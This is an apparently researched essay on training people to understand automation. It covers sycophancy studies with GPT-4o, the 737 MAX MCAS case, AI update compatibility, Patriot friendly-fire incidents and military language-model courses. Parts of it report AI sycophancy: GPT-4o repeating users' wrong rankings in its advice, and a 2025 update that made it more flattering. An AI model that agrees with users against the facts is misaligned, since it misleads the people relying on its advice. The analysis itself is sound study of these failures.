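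*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether better prompting could reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Sixty adults ranked items by their importance for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before training and twice afterwards. Everyone saw a short video about AI and sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general prompting rules, and the other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

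Participants who began with worse rankings got worse advice. Each additional wrong item in a participant's initial top six was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the advice. Compared with the general training, the specialised training made GPT-4o much less likely to repeat a wrong item at the same rank (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it did not reduce the overall share of participants' errors that reappeared in the advice, or make their final rankings more accurate.

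The training may therefore have changed the advice's appearance more than its quality. The specially trained group also started with closer agreement than the other group on a related measure, the order in which GPT-4o ranked the wrong items, so some of the later decline in its agreement may have been a return to a more typical level. Koyuturk and colleagues have not yet analysed which prompting strategies participants used. They also point out that a model may repeat a user's items simply because they are in its input, which would not count as agreement. If so, asking the model to be critical would not remove the cause as long as the user's ranking remained in the conversation.

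### A short account that could be taught

Each of these courses explained language models in its own way. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, proposes a minimal model that could serve as a common starting point. It rests on four distinctions, and a user could draw a practical prediction from each:

| Distinction | Mistake it is meant to prevent | A prediction a user could make |
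|---|---|---|
| Training and the finished product | Judging a product only by the fact that its model predicts words | The same model may do better on recent facts when it has web search |
| The learned probabilities and one answer | Taking one bland answer as all the model can produce | Other wording or settings may give a different answer |
| Memory in the model's weights, its current input and outside storage | Believing that the model learns from every chat, or that the product keeps nothing | A correction lasts only while it is in the input or the product stores it and brings it back |
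| Competence and agency | Taking fluent text as a sign of beliefs or intentions | Success on one task needs checking separately from success on another |

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during ordinary use, so telling a chatbot it made a mistake does not change the model. Lin's account of memory is probably the most useful part for everyday users, because it explains several puzzling behaviours with a short, memorable rule. The distinction between competence and agency is less secure as a lesson, because Lin's denial that current models have humanlike understanding or consciousness is a philosophical position as well as a description of how the products work.

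Lin uses two trials in medical diagnosis to illustrate the difference between a model and how people use it. In the first, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher, which could be due to chance. In a later trial, the physician and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. Accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. Separate assessments also keep a person's first guess out of the model's input, and such guesses caused the errors in the survival task. Changing the procedure may therefore help, even though a lesson on prompting did not.

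The minimal model is only partly the kind of "simple but complete" account that Boeing wanted for pilots. It is simple, but complete only as an outline of the product's parts. Like any general account of how these products work, it gives little help in judging a particular answer. Failure patterns could supply some of the missing detail for a particular language model.

Lin presents the model as a conceptual argument and reports no experiment in which people learned it. A fair test would teach it to one group, give another group an equally long lesson on using the product, and then ask both to predict what the product would do in unfamiliar situations. It should also measure whether they catch errors in real work, since Rismani and colleagues found that better understanding can coincide with worse checking. A questionnaire about attitudes or confidence would not be enough, because in the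 French school, pupils' ratings of their own views on AI and thinking habits had almost no relation to their scores.

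## What a software update does to what users have learned

A lesson about how a system behaves describes one version of it and may be wrong after an update. Airlines had this problem long before language models existed, sometimes with several versions in service at once.

### Three software versions at one airline

While Sarter and Woods were surveying 737-300 pilots, three slightly different versions of the flight-management software were in use, which explains many of the 54 reports of trouble with data entry. Most often, the pilots were trying to enter a new crossing restriction (an instruction to pass a point at a set altitude) during an approach. The required format and procedure depended on the software version. The computer rejected entries in the wrong format with the message "Invalid Entry", which did not help pilots find the correct format. They were often short of time, and the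 problem sometimes contributed to altitude violations.

The keystrokes a pilot had memorised for one version failed on another, even though the task was the same. But the computer rejected the entry, so the pilot knew immediately that something was wrong. When an update changes what the automation does with an input it accepts, the pilot gets no such signal.

### How aviation manages a change

Regulators approve the design of each version of an airliner, and its manuals describe that version. If pilots need to know something before the next manual revision, the manufacturer can send airlines a bulletin. The regulator can also issue a directive, which airlines must follow.

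When a manufacturer develops a new version of an existing aircraft, one group at the FAA decides whether the new version meets the safety standards for its design. A separate group, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, compares it with the old version and sets the minimum "differences training", which covers only what has changed.

This training has five levels, from A to E. At Level A, pilots may only have to read a bulletin or some highlighted pages, and nobody checks what they remember. Level B is for minor differences in procedure. Pilots can learn these from a lecture or a computer course, but they must then pass a test. Level D generally includes training in a full-flight simulator, and Level E requires either a simulator or the aircraft itself.

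The evaluation group publishes its decision in a report that also lists information the manufacturer must put in manuals and training materials. What pilots learn about a change therefore depends on what the group knows about it.

### The change that 737 MAX pilots did not learn about

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of the 737. Its larger engines sat farther forward and higher than the old ones, so the nose tended to pitch up further when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acted without a pilot's command and used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

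Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than 16 hours of Level B training. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing, a pilot could complete Level B on a tablet within hours, while simulator training would have cost airlines far more and taken pilots away from passenger flights. Boeing estimated the cost of simulator training for the MAX at $243.6 million.

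*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, cites the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting. According to the minutes, employees worried that presenting MCAS as new could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser. The staff accept that this description was technically accurate. Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says it repeatedly told regulators and customers about the system, by name and as something new.

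A later change to MCAS mattered more for training. Originally, MCAS could activate only in a high-speed, wind-up turn, a corkscrew manoeuvre that test pilots fly for certification and airline pilots would not normally encounter. Boeing described this version to the evaluation group in June 2015. It then extended the speed range from Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which includes the speeds around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff responsible for airworthiness about the extension, but not the evaluation group, which was responsible for training.

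In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the crew manual, within hours of senior managers approving the redesign. The FAA agreed. In August, the evaluation group provisionally set the training at Level B, still believing that MCAS worked only at high speed. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX saw it operate at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the Department of Justice, the two then concealed the change, and he asked the group to delete MCAS from its report. The group deleted it and published the report in 2017.

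Boeing accepted this account in the 2021 agreement, though a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. The department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing in May 2025, according to its case page, *United States v. Boeing Company*.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the accidents, gave the committee a different reason for leaving MCAS out. He said that training materials should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and omit details that are not useful to them. The principle is sound, and cost may not have been Boeing's only motive. But by Degani and Heymann's test, a pilot's model can leave out a detail only if its predictions remain correct. Boeing might therefore have been justified in omitting the original MCAS, which airline pilots would hardly ever encounter, but not a version that could move the stabiliser soon after take-off.

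### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false angle-of-attack reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crews also faced several alarms and alerts at once, which the NTSB thought had probably added to their confusion, according to Good Morning America.

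The Lion Air accident investigators pointed out that a crew unaware of MCAS could mistake its movement of the stabiliser for speed trim, although MCAS moves it faster. This would be an unusual kind of mode confusion, because the pilots had not learned the right explanation. Boeing had some warning, because in a 2012 simulator test one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result "catastrophic".

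Neither the bulletin Boeing sent pilots on 6 November 2018 nor the emergency directive the FAA issued the next day mentioned MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines in a message on 10 November. When the Ethiopian accident happened four months later, the software still relied on a single sensor. This second accident suggests that a written explanation was not enough, but it cannot show how much the crew had learned from the message or whether better training would have saved them.

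Boeing changed its position on simulator training in January 2020, as Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* recounts. The remedy for the poorly explained update combined better training with another update. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again that November, it required simulator training for all MAX pilots, and Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack became too high.

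### How a more accurate AI can make a team worse

MCAS was a hazard in itself, but an update can also cause harm when it makes a system better on average. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor is less likely to catch these mistakes because she has learned to trust the AI on those patients.

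Their compatibility score measures how far an update avoids this problem. Let *R*₁ be the cases the old model gets right and *R*₂ the cases the new one gets right. With vertical bars again standing for the number of cases in a set:

compatibility = |*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂| / |*R*₁|

The score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors.

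Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each one. The researchers had assigned the correct answers at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin made mistakes, for example on blue squares. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also pay for a guaranteed correct answer and break even.

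Marvin was right 80% of the time at first and 85% after the update. The payments make it possible to calculate what a player could earn from 100 objects, depending on where the new errors fall:

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Marvin, and the player knows its errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New Marvin, old rule, all 15 errors among the 20 old ones | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
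| New Marvin, old rule, all 15 errors on objects it used to get right | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| New Marvin, and the player has learned its new errors | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

The third row has a compatibility score of 65/80, or about 0.81, and the player loses nearly all their earnings. Relearning eventually helps, but only by 20 cents per 100 objects. A player who took 50 objects to abandon the old rule would lose $1.50 and need another 750 objects to earn it back.

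In the real game, players judged 150 objects, and the update came after the 75th. Players whose updated Marvin made mistakes on different kinds of object did worse than players who got no update. Those whose updated Marvin made only some of its old mistakes, such as misjudging small blue squares instead of all blue squares, did better. Scores fell after a disruptive update and then levelled off as players adjusted.

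These players had an easier task than most users of a language model. They saw the result of every decision immediately, and a few visible features defined Marvin's errors. A person who gets a wrong answer about tax law may not find out for months, if at all, so relearning could take much longer.

### What the compatibility score misses

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility for programs that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. They trained one version of each program on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The second version always had a higher AUC, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

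The lowest score means that the new program was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right. Such a program can give more right answers overall only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. AUC depends only on ranking, so it can rise even if the number of right yes-or-no answers falls. Some of the apparent incompatibility may therefore come from each program's cutoff between yes and no.

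Developers can train a new model to be more compatible. The usual training procedure penalises every error, and Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty for errors on cases the old model got right:

total penalty = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the ordinary penalty, *D* is the penalty for new errors, and *λ* sets how much *D* counts. At first, compatibility improved with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy a good deal. Their fuller paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), presents the same trade-off. Later work, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), uses the histories of individual users, since an update may disrupt one person's experience more than another's.

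Random sampling complicates the measure for language models. Suppose a model answers each question in a set correctly nine times out of ten. If a tester runs it twice, about 90% of the questions it got right the first time will also be right the second time, so the compatibility score will be about 0.9 even though the model hasn't changed. The tester therefore needs to compare the old model with itself before comparing it with the new one.

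The score also counts only new errors where users have learned to trust the model. It leaves out new successes where they have learned to distrust it, which can mislead people too.

### A warning that has gone out of date

The earlier example of a taught failure pattern, which fits 60 of 1,000 questions, shows how the second problem arises. Suppose an update reduces the model's errors from 100 to 40, of which only four fit the pattern:

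| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in total | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong answers among the 60 | 30 | 4 |
| Coverage | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Error ratio | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Total right if the user trusts the model on all 1,000 | 900 | 960 |
| Total right if the user answers the 60 unaided, with 80% accuracy | 918 | 952 |

A user who followed the lesson used to get 18 more answers right, but now gets eight fewer. Avoiding the model on those 60 questions now makes sense only for a user who would get more than 93% of them right. Yet the update may have a perfect compatibility score, because all 40 remaining errors could be among the original 100.

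An outdated warning does less harm here than the new errors did in Marvin's case. The user still gets more right answers than before the update, but fewer than they could. The loss is larger for someone with no good alternative to the model. A user who can only guess among four options would get 15 of the 60 right, compared with 56 from the model.

Lessons about real models can become outdated in the same way. Stringham and colleagues found five mathematics patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo. If someone learned all five and then switched to GPT-4o, at least four of those warnings would no longer meet the researchers' threshold.

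### Three changes that developers have described

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in late April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said it had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Results had looked good in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

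The model kept its name throughout, so a user who had learned that GPT-4o gave useful criticism of a business plan might have taken its newly enthusiastic replies as evidence that the plan was good. A compatibility score based on factual questions could have missed the change completely. OpenAI also said that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had included too little information.

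Behaviour can change even when the developer has not updated the model. In September 2025, Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. A user's later messages tended to go to the same kind of server, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

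Anthropic's usual tests had not clearly revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' reports also seemed inconsistent because the faults affected different people at different rates. A user who received worse answers could have wrongly concluded that the model itself had become worse at programming, and might have kept believing this after the faults ended.

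When a company retires a model, everything users know about that particular model becomes obsolete at once. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In August 2025, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as soon as GPT-5 replaced it, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Two weeks' notice gives users enough time to compare the old and new models on familiar tasks, but only if they see the announcement and know what to compare.

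### Helping users keep up

The simplest remedy is to keep the same model. Companies that build products on a language model can often request a dated version, which stays the same until the developer retires it. This lets them test a new version before their users get it. But a fixed version also keeps its old errors, which in the example means 100 wrong answers instead of 40. It also does not protect against server faults or changes the company makes to its own instructions and tools. Most users of chat products cannot choose a dated version.

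Release notes could help if they described behaviour. A user who had learned a warning about problems that mix fractions with whole numbers would know to drop it after reading "Now usually correct on problems that mix fractions with whole numbers", but would learn little from "Improved mathematics". Bansal and colleagues similarly suggest that a partly incompatible update may be acceptable if developers can explain to users how the model has changed.

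However, developers can describe only the changes they have found, and OpenAI's tests did not reveal the sycophancy before release. Developers may also have reasons to play down a change. Boeing benefited commercially from describing MCAS on the MAX in a way that required less training, which is a reason not to rely on the manufacturer alone. Independent testers could check the notes if developers gave them access to the old and new versions.

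Users and their employers can also retest a model themselves, which is easier for a known failure pattern than for overall accuracy. In the example, the error rate on questions that fit the pattern falls from 50% to about 7%. A tester could try 20 new questions of that kind and drop the warning if the model gets four or fewer wrong. This rule would lead to the wrong decision about 1% of the time for either version. The tester would need about 280 questions for each version to detect the fall in the overall error rate from 10% to 4% with reasonable reliability.

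A small test of old weaknesses cannot reveal new ones, so it also needs questions on which users normally trust the model. The best candidates are tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences and be hard to notice. Deciding which warnings to keep also means judging harm, and Stringham and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with the people affected.

Once testers know what has changed, they can teach it in a short refresher. Aviation divides its differences training into levels, and the effort spent on teaching a software update could be matched to the change in a similar way. A note may be enough for a new menu, but if the model fails in different ways than before, users need a few practice questions and a test. If a mistake could seriously harm someone, users should practise catching the new kind of error in realistic work. Giving such lessons after every small update to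 a chat product would be impractical, but a hospital or law firm could give them before adopting a new version.

The refresher also has to tell people which old rules to stop using. In the experiment with an AI assistant for videos, participants stayed confident after the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave wrong answers. Users may therefore keep trusting what they learned about a model after an update has made it false.

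## What military crews and staffs are taught about their systems

The armed forces also have to teach people how automation behaves, sometimes where a mistake can kill within seconds. Crew training for the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is a close counterpart to cockpit mode training. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, and investigators examined what the crews had learned about the automation. Military training on language models is much newer, and less of it is public.

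### Patriot's two modes

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot system as an engineering psychologist, the later years at the US Army Research Laboratory. He explains that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort the missile in flight, but has few ways to influence the computer's decisions before that.

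Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded skies where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. Hawley argues that Patriot's apparent success in that war made the Army complacent.

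### The shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and shot it down. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Afterward, the computers stayed in automatic mode, but commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired.

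Some time later, radar interference caused the displays to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but it detected a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. The two shootings killed three airmen.

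This was mode confusion. The standby setting held back an automatic action, as the panel altitude did in the 737 that would not descend, and the director removed the setting without expecting what followed. Hawley says the director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot its effect under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought that was unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

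Defense Science Board (2005), the unclassified summary of a Pentagon advisory panel's report, also criticises the training. It describes Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and says the Army had taught operators to "trust the system's software". The panel accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

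With those numbers, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong in most of its missile reports. Suppose the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile. It would have been right 99.9% of the time, yet 41 of its 50 missile reports would have been false. A crew that knew only the 99.9% figure would have misjudged how far to trust a warning. The real error rate is not public.

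Besides training, the panel cited the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed very poorly, and weak communications, which could leave a battery almost alone on the battlefield. A better-trained crew would still have lacked the information these systems should have provided. The panel judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success.

### What crews knew about misclassification

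According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot's software could misclassify the objects it tracked. Developers did not fully fix this in later upgrades, and the findings did not reach operator training or the units' procedures. Hawley leaves open whether anyone had told the units, but says that if so, the units did little about it.

Crews therefore continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Developers had assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but no one had tested whether they could.

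The 737-300 pilots who misunderstood the autothrottle lacked a rule for how it behaved. The Patriot crews also lacked a realistic idea of how often their automation could be wrong, and someone else in the organisation had the evidence to correct them. In that respect, the Patriot case is closer to the 737 MAX.

Much of the public account comes from Hawley, who had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and so had a position to defend. The Army board's report is classified, and he quotes only short passages from it. However, the Defense Science Board's panel reached the same conclusion about excessive trust several months before Hawley's team reported.

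### What Hawley wanted training to add

The Army board criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", in which crews practised fixed sequences. Hawley wanted training to build mental models instead, so that operators understand how the system's logic determines its actions and learn from experience when to trust it and when to check it more closely. That requires hands-on practice with what he calls "tough cases". In the terms Mumaw used for pilots, the drills taught "how", and Hawley wanted crews to learn more of the "when" and "why".

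Hawley quotes a passage from the panel's classified report that recommends confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, add that replaying the errors of 2003 would not be enough, because crews might learn to recognise those errors and miss different ones. Crews need practice in noticing that something does not fit and working out what to do, without coming to distrust everything the system reports.

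The Army adopted some of this. Hawley reports that by 2017 training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

In 2006, a unit preparing to test new Patriot software finished its training without meeting the performance objectives, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent in the test itself. In 2013, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, assessed a later test and said that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements".

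Hawley became less sure that training could solve the problem. People are poor at watching a system for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds, and by 2017 he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for that job. He still supported highly automated defence against large missile attacks, where people would be too slow.

### Courses for GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil. The site gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models for unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

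At the launch, the Department of War offered all employees free training "designed to build confidence in using AI". That aim seems incomplete after Patriot, because users can also have too much confidence. A photo caption in *GenAI Excite Day* (2026), from the military's media service DVIDS, mentions introductory videos and a specialist course on building agents, which are models set up for particular tasks. Google Cloud says it runs regular training sessions with the Pentagon's AI office.

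DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training, which had a waiting list. That is about 3% of the users at the time, though the count may not include people who only watched the videos.

The Marine Corps goes further in *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), an order signed in May that requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to take an online course by 31 December. The course lasts about 45 minutes and covers basic concepts, practical uses and examples. Marines take it only once, and new recruits have 12 months after entry-level training to complete it. The order encourages civilian staff to take it too. In Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026), a spokesman said that experts discuss policy and operational uses in interview-style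 segments.

Other courses are local. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma with sessions on prompts, agents and "model behavior". The Michigan National Guard ran a three-day course, with the first two days for command staff and leaders, according to NGAUS, the Guard's national association.

Mumaw's three layers give a rough way to sort what these descriptions contain:

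| Layer | What the training or rules cover | What is unclear from the public descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the tool | Getting started, writing prompts, building agents | How much supervised practice users get |
| When to use it | Examples from daily work, limits on sensitive data, the duty to check results | Which tasks a particular model does badly |
| Why it behaves as it does | Basic AI concepts, "model behavior" at Tinker | Whether the lessons explain particular kinds of error |

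The Marine course is behind a login, so outsiders cannot judge how well it covers the last two layers. According to the order, the course "emphasizes awareness rather than technical expertise" and should leave Marines motivated to keep experimenting with AI in a "risk-informed" way. Units must record who has completed it, but the order does not mention a test of whether Marines can spot a wrong answer. The course's short length does not show that it is ineffective, since Fan and colleagues' 15-minute tutorial had a measurable effect. The Marine Corps plans intermediate and advanced courses for the 2027 fiscal year.

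The clearest warnings are in the rules. Smith (2026) reports in *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* that the Marine Corps tells users that answers may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Users must verify answers independently before putting them in official products, and remain accountable for the result. They may not enter classified or personally identifiable information. According to Joint Base San Antonio, GenAI.mil also reminds users to double-check everything. Like any general warning, this advice doesn't help a user with an hour to check a 40-page summary decide where to start.

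### Changing tools and suppliers

Many military users had to change tools soon after learning one. The Air Force Research Laboratory released the chatbot NIPRGPT in June 2024, and it had 700,000 users before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The magazine also reported that the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 and introduced its own language-model workspace within weeks.

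The Air Force then shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025, months earlier than planned. It told staff to move their work and data to GenAI.mil or another approved system, according to a memo obtained by DefenseScoop. The Marines also began retiring NIPRGPT in January. What users had learned about NIPRGPT's mistakes might not apply to the system that replaced it.

A dispute with Anthropic forced another change. Its model Claude had until recently been the only AI model approved for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused to accept limits beyond those set by law. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered a six-month phase-out. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some users were slow to comply because they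 considered Claude better than the alternatives.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping a model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Defence users told Capacity that a full replacement could take up to 18 months. That estimate includes rebuilding and revalidating software that depends on Claude, so it does not show how long a person takes to learn a new model.

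GenAI.mil users can now also choose between suppliers. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that ChatGPT Mil joined the site on 31 August. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok as a way to get "a first, second and third opinion". Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because models can make the same mistake. People who use all three also have to learn the weaknesses of each.

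### Basic cautions or practice on failures

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, comes closest to saying that ordinary users need only basic cautions. In June 2026, he responded to concerns about risk by pointing to written policies and guardrails. Speaking of "the average employee" rather than people fighting wars, he said, "The same rules apply to your web browser."

The time required for training supports his position. A one-day exercise for 1.5 million users would take 1.5 million working days, and many of those users only need the tool for job descriptions and similar paperwork. But Michael's comparison was mainly about forbidden uses, and it works less well for errors, because a browser usually leads to a page whose source the reader can judge, whereas a language model writes the answer itself. In one of his own examples, AI could cut the staff time for a report to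 Congress from 200 hours to five, and those five hours would have to include finding the mistakes.

The argument for practising on failures comes mainly from Hawley and Mares, who wrote about missile crews. Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, supports part of it for language models. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, he says that people should learn how the technology works and how it applies to their own duties. But he emphasizes making the tool useful and does not propose exercises on its errors.

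Planning staffs have more reason to do such exercises than most office workers. Michael said that people still drew up target lists without AI, but that AI could help decide when to strike, using the weather and the positions of friendly forces. A wrong position could get people killed. Planners also usually have more time than a Patriot crew with ten seconds, so a habit of checking is more likely to help them.

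In one possible exercise, planners would receive several AI summaries of orders they know well. Some would be correct, while others would leave out a restriction or rely on an order that a later one had replaced. The instructor would not tell planners which were correct. The instructor would then count the errors they missed and the correct statements they rejected. Counting the rejections matters because a planner who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the tool. Following Hawley and Mares, the instructor would also vary the errors so that planners did not learn to look only for the kind they saw last.

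*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on AI weapons by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to relying on operators at all. It argues that brittle and opaque systems are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and calls for certification before the military awards a contract. Hawley would partly agree, since he blamed Patriot's design and testing as well as its training. Certification would also help instructors, because they cannot build realistic exercises around failures that nobody has measured.
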